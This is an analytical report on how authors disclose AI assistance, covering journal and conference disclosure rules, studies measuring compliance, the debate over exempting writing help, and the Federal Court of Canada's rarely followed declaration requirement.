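# Disclosure of AI assistance: how the practice weakens and what oversight loses

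## What disclosing AI assistance means and how to tell whether the practice is weakening

A disclosure of AI assistance is a statement, by the person responsible for a piece of work, that an AI system helped make it. Scientific journals began asking authors for such statements in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and some courts, newspapers and open-source software projects make similar requests. A disclosure rule is any requirement or request of this kind. Some rules cover every use of generative AI, others cover only certain tasks, and many let authors decide which uses are worth mentioning.

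Most disclosures are short. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million articles, found that the standard disclosure in engineering journals is a single sentence that names a tool and a purpose, such as improving the grammar. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of an online form that helps researchers write disclosures, ends with a fuller one. In it, the researchers report using ChatGPT 5.2 to polish the language, make tables, debug statistical code and build part of the form, and for some help in refining their interpretations. They state that they reviewed and verified all the output and take full responsibility for the content.

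### Who uses a disclosure

A reviewer or editor sees the disclosure statement before publication and can use it to decide what to check more closely, such as the references if a chatbot searched the literature or the code if a model wrote the analysis. A reader sees the finished work, perhaps years later, and has only the information the author left in it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, so a lawyer who knows that a model drafted the other side's brief has good reason to look up every case in it. Auditors and incident investigators usually arrive last, when the people who did the work may have left or forgotten the details.

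These people look in different places, so the location of a disclosure matters. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends in *Use of AI by Authors* that authors describe their use of AI in both the cover letter, which goes to the editor, and the submitted work. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) similarly proposes that computer science conferences require a statement in the paper for readers and a separate field in the submission form for reviewers and the organisers who supervise them.

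Stating only that AI was used helps none of them much. One panellist in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a discussion among journal editors, pointed out that an editor can hardly interpret such a statement unless the author explains what the AI was used for.

### Disclosure, certification and responsibility

DAISY's statement combines disclosure with certification and acceptance of responsibility, which people often confuse with it. A certification is a signed statement that someone checked the work, and it need not mention AI. For example, a lawyer can certify that every cited case exists without revealing how the brief was written. Accepting responsibility means agreeing to answer for errors, whoever or whatever introduced them. Under the ICMJE recommendations, humans are responsible for any AI-assisted material they submit, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in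 some circumstances.

An author can disclose AI use honestly and completely and still do careless work. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that disclosure documents the use of a model, but responsible use requires "authorial warrant", the author's ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the work. His example is a researcher who asks a model to suggest references. The delegation is routine if the researcher then assesses every source independently, but if the model's list settles which sources count, the model has shaped the researcher's judgment. The same disclosure would fit both cases. Mirończuk grants that a complete record can still support scrutiny, and this is the practical case for disclosure, since the record shows a checker where to start. By contrast, a certification on its own offers assurance but doesn't show where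 the risk lay.

Authors seldom supply all three elements. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, and 71% expected a disclosure to include a statement of responsibility. They then examined 13,867 disclosures from two large AI conferences and found such a statement in 23% of those from ICLR 2026 submissions and 2% of those from EMNLP 2025 papers. The survey respondents chose to take part and probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues, so the 71% may be high, but even a much lower figure would exceed the rates found in the disclosures.

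### Four measures of weakening

"Disclosure is declining" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

**Whether a rule exists.** A judge can withdraw an order, and a software project can narrow its policy. Journals, however, have moved towards more rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals and found that 3,556 required disclosure in January 2025. By October, nearly 800 more did.

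The compliance rate is the share of people who disclosed their AI use, out of everyone who used AI in a way the rule covers. It can fall even if the rule doesn't change.

**Disclosures vary in how much they contain.** *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 recent articles in journals with disclosure policies and found disclosures in 14. Eight were vague acknowledgements, five described the use in some detail, and one gave enough documentation for an outsider to retrace part of the process. The sample is too small and selective to yield a general percentage, but the grading shows differences that a plain count would miss. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one three-paragraph statement repeated word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It included every element their survey respondents wanted, but its repetition across unrelated papers suggests that it did not describe what any particular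 group of authors had done.

**Whether the disclosure stays in the permanent record**

Most of the journals that He and Bu studied ask for the statement in the article, but a few collect it through the cover letter or the submission system, where later readers may never see it. In software, a disclosure may be a trailer, which is a structured line at the end of a commit message (the message attached to a recorded change in the code). Anyone who rewrites the message can delete the line.

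These measures can move in opposite directions. A ready-made sentence makes it easy to comply but may make the disclosure uninformative. A structured form takes more effort, but *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reports that it can help authors write more complete statements.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

The figure that journals and researchers most often publish is a disclosure count, the number of disclosures made, or that count as a share of all papers. Neither is a compliance rate. Take an invented example, in which each author writes one paper:

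| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who use AI | 100 | 600 |
| Authors who disclose it | 20 | 60 |
| Users who stay silent | 80 | 540 |
| Compliance rate | 20% | 10% |

The number of disclosures triples, but the compliance rate halves because the number of users grows sixfold. The rate falls whenever the number of users grows by a larger factor than the number of disclosures. If the field publishes 1,000 papers each year, the share of all papers with a disclosure rises from 2% to 6%, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that researchers were becoming more open.

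Real figures can be misread in the same way. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that the share of manuscripts declaring AI use at 13 JAMA Network medical journals rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, a factor of about 2.6. The declarations alone don't show whether compliance improved, because that depends on how much actual use grew. Compliance improved if use at those journals grew by less than that factor and got worse if it grew by more.

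The number of disclosures can also rise because more authors are asked for one. The share of the engineering articles with a disclosure rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025, but *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* attributes the level of disclosure largely to where authors are asked to disclose. The publisher Elsevier, which requests a separate declaration, accounts for a disproportionate share of the statements.

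The compliance rate can't be lower than the share of all papers with a disclosure, because the papers that used AI can't outnumber all papers. At ICLR 2026, 64% of submissions carried a disclosure, so compliance must have been at least about 64%, provided that nearly all the statements reported some actual use. Where the share is 4%, the minimum is too low to be informative.

### Estimating the number of users

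Turning a count of disclosures into a disclosure rate requires an estimate of how many people used AI, including those who didn't disclose it. Surveys are one way to get that estimate. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found disclosures in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, after the group had made disclosure mandatory. Surveys from about the same time put the share of researchers who use AI at 50% to 76%. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give a valid compliance rate (it would be 7% to 11%), because the surveys asked people whether they use AI in their research, while the journals counted manuscripts. A researcher who uses a chatbot every week may still have written a given paper without it, a caution that *Estimating the prevalence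 of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also raises. AlFayyad and colleagues concluded only that authors may be underreporting.

People may also misreport their AI use in surveys. *Underreporting of AI use* reports that self-reported surveys of the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. It asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use, and the answers differed by about 30 points. KQED noted that students may understate their own use, overestimate that of others, or both. If researchers behave like these students, surveys undercount users and make compliance look better than it is.

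The alternative is an AI detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether AI produced it. The American Association for Cancer Research ran one on submissions to its ten journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that it flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 and 10% of methods sections. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature* as reporting that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it.

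That percentage depends heavily on which section of the manuscript is checked for AI text. If 5% of manuscripts carried a disclosure (an invented figure), compliance would be about 22% measured against flagged abstracts and about 50% measured against flagged methods sections. False alarms explain little of the difference, because the detector flagged very few manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The harder problem is that it could not distinguish text that AI had drafted from text that AI had translated or edited. Where a rule exempts light editing, a detector will count people who had nothing to disclose, and so understate compliance. It will also miss people who used AI for ideas or data analysis but wrote the prose themselves, which will tend to overstate compliance.

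### Decay, and norms that never took hold

Compliance with a disclosure rule may be low because people once disclosed routinely and then stopped, or because they never started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an account by Cristina Bicchieri that helps distinguish the two. On this account, people follow a social norm provided they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. These expectations take longer to form than a journal takes to publish a rule, and they may never form. A norm has decayed only if the expectations once existed and then weakened.

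The invented example could have come about in two ways. The original 100 users may have kept disclosing at 20%, which gives 20 disclosures, while the 500 newcomers supplied the other 40, a rate of 8%. In that case the original users didn't stop disclosing, but the norm failed to spread to the newcomers. Alternatively, everyone may have disclosed at 10% in the second year. The original group would then have made only 10 disclosures, half as many as before, and the practice would have decayed among them. Telling these cases apart requires following the same people, or at least the same kind of author under the same rule, over time.

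Most of the journal figures start too low to show decay. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that disclosures rose from 0.01% early that year to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The norm seems to have barely formed and to be growing slowly. Most ICLR submissions include disclosures, so a later fall there could fairly be called decay, but one year's figure is not enough to establish a trend.

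A disclosure norm may form more slowly when papers carry no statement about AI use. A paper with undisclosed AI use looks the same as one produced without AI, so a newcomer who reads fifty articles without a disclosure cannot tell whether colleagues are avoiding AI or ignoring the rule.

### Audits, investigations and the evidence trail

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an audit as an independent examination of records and activities to see whether controls are adequate and people follow policy. An incident investigation starts with something that has gone wrong and works backwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions of an AI incident differ. The public AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the European Union's AI Act largely limits "serious incident" to harm that has occurred. Under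 either definition, the investigator has to establish what the system did, why, and which part of the system or its supply chain contributed. The findings may have to withstand a challenge in court, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats as the defining feature of forensic work.

Both kinds of inquiry rely on an evidence trail, the records that let an outsider later reconstruct who or what did a piece of work. NIST's handbook chapter *Audit Trails* describes the "audit trail" of computer security as a series of records of computer events. An evidence trail is broader and can also include drafts, correspondence and the disclosure itself.

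Much of this evidence disappears unless someone decides beforehand to keep it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the full text a model processed to produce an answer exists only briefly, and that operators rarely save it. Providers also update their models without notice, so an investigator who repeats the request months later may be testing a different system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that developers store complete activity logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation requires. Storage costs and users' privacy are reasons to keep the default period short.

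Early disclosure is therefore more useful than a late admission, because an investigator who knows from the outset which tool a programmer or author used can ask its provider for logs while they still exist. Disclosures alone don't let an auditor check compliance with a disclosure rule, because they identify only the people who complied. The auditor also needs a list of all the work in which people used AI.

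## Research papers: rules in most journals, declarations in few articles

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some researchers listed it as a co-author of their papers. Journal editors objected that an author must be able to answer for the work, which a program cannot do. In 2023 the ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on editorial standards, ruled out AI authorship and told researchers to declare their use of AI. Springer Nature, Elsevier, Wiley and other large publishers revised their instructions to match. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, list the reasons supporters gave for disclosure: it would stop researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, let readers judge claims with AI's weaknesses in mind, and help editors check that a submission followed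 their policy.

The early instructions differed in how much detail they called for. COPE asked which tool the authors had used and how. Under the ICMJE's 2024 wording, authors were to report writing help in the acknowledgments, and AI-assisted data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. The World Association of Medical Editors also asked for every prompt used to generate new text.

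### What journals ask for now, and what they exempt

In January 2026 the ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Under the principles in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors who use AI at any stage of preparing a manuscript should disclose the tool and its purpose, and every journal should have an AI policy and tell its authors about it. Under the ICMJE's instructions on authors, journals should also ask about AI at submission. Neither text makes an exception for language editing. The JAMA journals went further in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), they now require a specific statement in the acknowledgments and forbid some uses, such as generating references or writing letters to the editor.

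Springer Nature makes an exception for "AI assisted copy editing", which needs no declaration under the *Nature* policy that Hosseini and colleagues quote. The exemption covers improvements to the readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone of a human-written text, which may include wording changes. It excludes "autonomous content creation". An author who had a chatbot rephrase most sentences of a finished draft could therefore have nothing to declare at *Nature*, but would have to describe the same work at a journal that follows the ICMJE.

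The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) lets editors decide whether to require disclosure. Its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) allow a journal to treat AI help with writing like a spell checker, but warn that editors may struggle to tell whether AI drafted a text and a person revised it, or the reverse.

Disclosure rules also vary in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences, most of them borrowed from one of the field's four big societies. The Association for Computing Machinery tells authors to disclose if in doubt, while the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) bases the requirement on factors such as whether the generated text is new. None of the four societies' policies specifies what details a disclosure should contain, and all four have barely changed since 2023.

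A few journals decided against a disclosure rule. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* said it would not ask about AI use because its office could not screen for it consistently. By contrast, the *Annals of Mathematics* refused papers generated with AI products. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* reported in July 2026 that there was still no common standard.

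### Five million papers and 76 disclosures

He and Bu's 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is the largest attempt to find out what these rules achieve. It covered 5,114 journals from the top quarter of the Journal Citation Reports, a standard ranking, and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model classified the journals' policies, a second checked its work, and people settled the disagreements. As of January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Twenty-seven journals prohibited AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The other 1,529 journals had no policy that the researchers could identify.

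He and Bu estimated the amount of AI text from word frequencies, since language models use some adjectives more often than human authors do and others less often. They pooled the abstracts of a group of papers, counted the adjectives, and treated the counts as a mixture of two known patterns, one from human writing (P) and one from AI text (Q). They then calculated the AI share α for which (1 − α)P + αQ best fits the observed counts. This gives an estimate for the group but can't show whether any single paper contains AI text. Two other word-based methods produced nearly the same curve over time. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector that they ran on 30 abstracts per month, agreed less closely.

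The estimated share of AI text rose from 2023 onwards, at similar rates in journals with and without policies. The difference between their monthly growth rates was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.72).

This result is limited evidence on whether disclosure rules work, because almost all the policies permit AI for writing and editing. There is little reason to expect them to reduce AI use, and a disclosure rule could work perfectly without changing it. He and Bu also lacked the dates on which journals adopted their policies. They classified each journal by its 2025 policy, so a paper from 2023 may count as published under a rule that did not yet exist.

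The search for disclosures gives more direct evidence of compliance. He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, of which 75,172 had appeared since 2023. A program looked for passages that mentioned AI tools together with words such as "used" or "assisted". A language model then kept only the passages in which authors disclosed help with writing, because many of the others described AI as part of the experiment. This left 76 papers, about 0.1% of those published since 2023. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

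The rise from 0.01% to 0.43% is based on very few papers. The sample contains about 40,000 papers from 2023, or roughly 10,000 per quarter, so 0.01% is a single paper. It contains 4,513 papers from 2025, so 0.43% is at most 19. Other studies also found an increase, so the direction is believable, but these counts are too small to justify calling it a 43-fold increase. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with policies, which is close to those journals' share of the whole list. This gives no sign that policies make disclosure more common, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few papers.

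### Asking authors on a form

Journals can also ask authors directly whether they used AI, as BMJ Group has done with every submission since April 2024. AlFayyad and colleagues found a declaration in an average of 5.7% of manuscripts over seven months. The share rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a news report on the study. In the JAMA Network journals, according to the same report, the share grew from 1.7% in August 2023 to 6.0% in October 2025.

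Authors cannot overlook a mandatory question, yet roughly 94% of the BMJ submissions disclosed no AI use. The researchers suggest that authors were either unsure which uses counted or reluctant to admit them, and conclude in their preprint that mandatory questions may have "only limited value".

Among those who declared AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing, and 31% did not name the tool. Only 15 of 25,114 manuscripts reported help with code, which seems low for a field that does much of its statistics in code.

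Only 399 of the BMJ submissions reported using AI for any purpose other than better writing. If the group had exempted writing help, as *Nature* does, and authors had answered accordingly, the disclosure figure would have been about 1.6% instead of 5.7%, with no change in authors' use of AI or their honesty.

### Computer science conferences

Disclosure rates in computer science are many times higher. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to extract statements from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. They found disclosures in 64% of the ICLR submissions and 40% of the EMNLP papers. Neither conference enforced its policy strictly. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, while EMNLP accepted a statement in either the paper or the submission checklist.

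In 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures, the authors declared that AI had edited the paper, which puts the minimum compliance rate at about 62%.

At both conferences, the statements most often disclosed editing text and editing code, yet the computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought that polishing a paper rarely needs a disclosure. They considered disclosure most necessary for generating synthetic data sets, which about 2% of the statements mentioned. Far more people presumably use AI to polish prose than to make data, so the difference does not necessarily mean concealment. About half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI, the detail that survey respondents wanted least.

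One statement of this kind recurred word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors report that a language model refined the wording and improved readability but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. The 95 papers did not come from overlapping teams, although Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that they did. Pangram, an AI detector, classified the statement as AI-generated. Most likely, authors asked a chatbot for a disclosure and pasted in the result, or copied the text from one another. The 95 papers make up less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, so they have little effect on the total.

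### Economists who disclose without a journal's rule

Economists circulate their research as working papers, often long before a journal accepts it, and usually thank the people who helped. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) examined 56,585 such papers from 24 series and recorded every explicit statement that the authors had used generative AI. He treats these statements as voluntary, though some authors may have had a future journal's rule in mind. In his own acknowledgment, which is more specific than most, Fourie credits one model with drafting the text, another with editing it, and a third with helping to prepare code and check documents.

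| Period | Working papers that disclose AI use |
|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 0.5% |
| January–June 2024 | 1.9% |
| January–June 2025 | 6.2% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4% |
| July–October 2026 | 21.1% |

The share of papers with a disclosure grew by a factor of 3.4 between the first half of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. AI use may have grown too, but it cannot exceed 100% of papers, so the proportion of users who disclosed must have risen unless fewer than about 30% of the papers from early 2025 involved AI. A 2024 survey that *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites found that 81% of researchers used AI for some part of their work. The share of papers involving AI will be lower than that, but a figure below 30% in the following year is hard to believe. The economics arXiv, an open repository where disclosure is more common, supplied a growing part of the sample, but the share of papers with a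 disclosure roughly tripled in the institutional series alone. Disclosure therefore seems to be spreading in economics without journal rules requiring it.

The economists' disclosures differ in content from the medical and computer science statements. Of those Fourie could classify, about four in five mention coding, data work, literature search or analysis, and most of the rest mention only writing. These economists were left largely to their own judgment, and they mainly reported the uses that could affect their results.

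### Why one practice yields 0.4% and 64%

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Disclosures of writing help in published articles, early 2025 | 0.43% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Declarations in a mandatory part of the submission process, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Fourie | Voluntary statements on any AI use in working papers, late 2026 | 21% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Statements in the paper or a checklist, EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
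| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Statements in submitted papers, with a separate section encouraged, ICLR 2026 | 64% |

A search of published articles finds only declarations that authors wrote in the article, that editors left in, and that match the search terms. It misses declarations made in a cover letter or submission system, as well as papers that were never published. At the JAMA journals, authors declared AI use more often for manuscripts that they withdrew before review or that editors rejected than for manuscripts that editors accepted or sent back for revision. The count also depends on what qualifies as a disclosure. He and Bu excluded statements about AI in data analysis or coding, the kind that economists make most often.

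A submission form reaches every author, so its figures don't depend on where authors put a disclosure statement or how well a program finds it. But the answers are usually private, so colleagues won't see a "no", and giving one takes no effort.

Reviewers can see a disclosure section in the manuscript, and at ICLR anyone can, because the conference posts its submissions online. Authors preparing a paper can see that others have included such a section and can copy its format. In the terms of Bicchieri's account of social norms, they learn that other people comply. This may explain part of ICLR's high figure, but nobody has tested it, for example by randomly assigning authors to disclose on a form or in a visible section.

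The field and date differ as well as the method. Computer scientists took up these tools early, and surveys find them more open than most researchers about both using and disclosing them. ICLR 2026 also came more than a year after the BMJ study. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a journal would raise disclosure from 6% to 64% by adding a section. EMNLP authors work in much the same field as ICLR's but disclosed far less often, which hints at the limits of what adding a section can achieve.

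### How much of the gap is rule-breaking

He and Bu estimate that 40 papers show signs of AI for each one that discloses its use. For several reasons, this ratio is not enough to conclude that 39 of every 40 authors who used AI broke a rule.

Some of those authors had no rule to follow, because nearly a third of the journals had no identifiable policy in January 2025 and others adopted theirs after the papers in question. Where a rule existed, it may have exempted language editing. He and Bu say their method cannot distinguish polishing from the generation of new text, so they could not test whether authors observed that distinction.

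The detection may be wrong, because formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can resemble AI text, as He and Bu acknowledge. The search for statements may also have missed some. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) covers more than 2,000 published articles and found statements in a much higher share, about 2.5% according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY*. The gap could come from differences between fields or from a search limited to statements about writing help.

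A rough calculation shows that detector error and missed disclosures cannot explain the gap by themselves. Even on the generous assumption that half of the apparent AI use was a false alarm and the search found only half of the disclosures, the ratio of uses to disclosures falls only from 40 to 1 to 10 to 1. To close the rest of the gap, nine out of ten of the remaining uses would have to be exempt or outside any rule. That is a large proportion, but language help makes up most of what authors declare wherever journals ask about it, and some publishers exempt it. Exemptions might therefore explain much of the gap, but nobody has measured how many of the undisclosed uses they cover.

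The ratio has a further weakness because He and Bu divided one total by another without checking whether the papers that disclosed AI use were also the ones that looked AI-written. Fourie had both pieces of information for 13,713 economics papers. Of these, 992 disclosed AI use and 1,139 were flagged by a detector set to catch only strong resemblance to AI prose. Only 137 papers were in both groups, so 12% of the flagged papers disclosed AI use, whereas dividing the totals would give 87%. The detector did not flag 86% of the disclosing papers, in many cases presumably because AI was used on the data or code and not the prose. A ratio of totals can be much too high or much too low, and the direction of any error in He and Bu's ratio is unknown.

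The BMJ data avoid these problems because they don't depend on a detector or a search of published text, but they don't show how many authors used AI. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which between 28% and 76% of researchers said they had used AI in their research. Even the lowest figure is about five times the share of manuscripts with a declaration. Surveys of people and counts of manuscripts aren't directly comparable, but the mismatch would have to be very large to explain that gap. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported".

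The evidence makes it very likely that many authors break disclosure rules, but it is not enough to estimate how many. There is also little evidence that disclosure is declining, since the share of papers with a disclosure rose in every series here that covers more than one period.

### Should authors have to disclose help with writing?

If language help accounts for most disclosures and probably for much of the undisclosed use, it matters whether journals should ask about it. Hosseini and colleagues, some of whom previously argued for mandatory disclosure, now think journals should not. Their proposal covers only revising existing text for grammar, style and readability. They still object to passing off newly generated text as one's own, because it draws on earlier publications and obscures whose ideas it contains.

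Hosseini and colleagues address each of the original reasons for disclosure. On credit, they argue that AI is becoming an ordinary writing tool, and nobody acknowledges a word processor. On helping readers evaluate a paper, they point out that a useful statement would have to identify the affected sentences and perhaps the prompts. Authors will not keep such records while they write, so readers get a blanket sentence that tells them almost nothing. Editors don't need the information to apply their policies, because no journal that Hosseini and colleagues know of bans AI for writing assistance.

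Hosseini and colleagues also think the requirement can cause harm. A statement about language help can reveal that a paper's authors are not native English speakers, and reviewers may hold that against them. Experiments on disclosure and trust, covered in a later section, give authors some reason to worry. Because nobody can reliably detect AI editing, Hosseini and colleagues consider a mandate to disclose it unenforceable and therefore superfluous.

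The opposing view is that every use should be declared. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues that statements should be precise enough for readers to separate the author's own draft from what AI did to it, and should put substantial uses in a separate category. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that "light editing" has no clear boundaries and that publishers should stop exempting it. He compared silence about AI to hiding a conflict of interest and called it "a lie".

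Glynn's comparison shows a weakness in the enforcement argument. Journals also rely on authors' honesty about conflicts of interest, yet few people conclude that those declarations should be optional. A detector that cannot recognise AI editing also cannot reliably tell it from AI drafting, so the same argument would require journals to stop asking about drafted text, which Hosseini and colleagues do not want.

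Their point about usefulness is much stronger. The ICLR statements are consistent with it, since thousands of authors declared that a model polished their English and 95 papers did so in identical words. The economists' statements suggest that authors with more freedom will often report what a reader needs to know, though most economics papers still contain no statement. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a middle course based on their survey, with disclosure mandatory for tasks such as proposing hypotheses or generating data, recommended for code and drafting, and optional for polishing.

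The difficulty for any exemption is still the boundary between editing and drafting. Hosseini and colleagues reply that it is clear enough, because a model delivers what the user requests, and a request to fix grammar differs from a request to write a paragraph. The boundary is clear to the author, who knows what the request was, but not to an editor or investigator who has only the finished paper. Under an exemption, they cannot tell whether a paper without a statement involved no AI, a permitted edit, or an undeclared draft.

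Hosseini and colleagues suggest adding machine-readable checkboxes to the submission system and making the answers public only when the journal publishes the paper. The boxes would take a few seconds to complete, and the delay would protect authors from prejudice during review. Under this proposal the boxes would be voluntary, so an empty one would be as ambiguous as silence is now. The delay would protect authors just as well if the boxes were compulsory.

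## The Federal Court of Canada: a mandatory declaration that few lawyers file

Courts have more power than journals over the people who write for them, because a judge can start contempt proceedings or order a lawyer to pay the other side's costs. The Federal Court of Canada made disclosure of AI use mandatory in December 2023, but it counted no more than five disclosures in the first year and a half. The court is a national trial court that mostly hears requests for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a government decision was lawful. The great majority of these requests concern immigration.

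### What litigants must declare

The first version of the rule, a notice dated 20 December 2023, applied to lawyers and people representing themselves. If AI had generated any content in a document, the litigant had to disclose this in its first paragraph. The Canadian Bar Association had urged wider and longer consultation. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*, the office of Chief Justice Paul Crampton replied that the notice reflected two years of committee work and feedback from experts and stakeholders.

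In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, published the same day, technology lawyer Sookman (2023) objected that a declaration is unnecessary once a person has properly checked the text. Sookman also pointed out that the rule covered witness statements and expert reports, so a lawyer could break it because a witness or expert had not mentioned using AI.

The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, as revised in May 2024, requires litigants to declare content that AI created directly, whether in the whole document or in particular paragraphs. The test is whether AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". Litigants need not declare AI that only suggested changes or criticised a human draft, if a person then considered the suggestions and made any changes by hand. Software that can't generate new content, such as voice recognition,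 is exempt. Expert reports are also exempt, because the court expects experts to describe any AI use in their methodology.

The court also promised that a declaration in itself "will not attract an adverse inference", meaning that judges won't hold it against the person who makes it. The requirement covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Lawyers already owe the court professional duties, but the court said it would be unfair to place extra duties only on the self-represented.

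The revision answered some of Sookman's objections, but a lawyer who has checked every word of an AI draft must still declare it. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, confirmed this in a video described in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). He told lawyers to ask whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after confirming that each case exists. Lawyers must also declare it if they paste part of an AI assessment of the other side's argument into a submission or use AI to translate a decision, but not if they only use it to check grammar.

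These examples leave some cases unclear. The notice exempts recommendations, and a list of leading cases could be considered one. Diner also said the rule does not cover legal research software, although some research tools now generate text. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), a representative of intellectual property lawyers was still asking in May 2025 when a declaration was required.

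### Three or four declarations in 28,000 filings

By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Crampton later said on a Canadian Bar Association podcast that there were "only three or four" in all of 2024, out of almost 28,000 filings (CBA National, *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*). The minutes from May 2025 list "only 4–5 at last check". That October, Crampton told a reporter only that there had been very few. No later count appears to be public. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court did not take part when a legal magazine asked Canada's courts about AI in April 2026.

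The 28,000 filings are probably new cases, not individual documents. Immigration filings alone exceeded 24,000 that year, and Diner used the same figure for the cases he expected. A case usually involves several documents, so the share of documents with a declaration was probably even lower than the one in 7,000 that Crampton's figures imply. The court may have missed some declarations, since they appear in the text of each document and Crampton did not explain how they were counted. But even if it missed nine out of ten, there were only about 40 declarations in total.

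These counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared using AI in a way the rule covers. Crampton offered three explanations for the low count: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately disregarding it. If the first were true, the low count would be no cause for concern.

Crampton had reason to doubt the first explanation. He said in Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. The minutes record a similar response at a meeting on immigration law. A show of hands is weak evidence about filings, because a lawyer who uses AI to summarise documents or check grammar can raise a hand and have nothing to declare. People who attend such events may also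 be keener on AI than their colleagues, and people who represent themselves in court are mostly absent.

Even so, compliance must have been very low unless AI use that required a declaration was extremely rare. Suppose half of litigants used AI, but it wrote part of a filing in only one in fifty of their cases. Declarations would then have been required in about 280 cases in 2024, and four declarations would mean compliance of about 1.4%. For compliance to reach 50%, only about eight of the 28,000 cases could have required one.

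The norm of declaring AI use never took hold in the Federal Court, so there was no established practice to weaken. The number of declarations hardly changed between late 2024 and May 2025, while the court expected its caseload to grow to about 35,000 in 2025. Declarations were so rare that a lawyer could read opponents' filings for years without seeing one to use as an example.

### From videos to costs orders

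The court first tried to explain the requirement, posting Diner's video and a French one by Justice Sébastien Grammond in November 2024. The English video had just over 400 views when Schmitz reported on it a few days later. In 2025 the court started issuing warnings. Under practice guidelines issued that June, anyone who fails to comply may have to pay costs or explain why they should not be held in contempt (quoted in Reingold and Burns, 2025, *AI in Canada*). In October, days before he retired, Crampton said the court "won't hesitate" to use these powers, because it could not have people "thumbing their noses at our practice directions".

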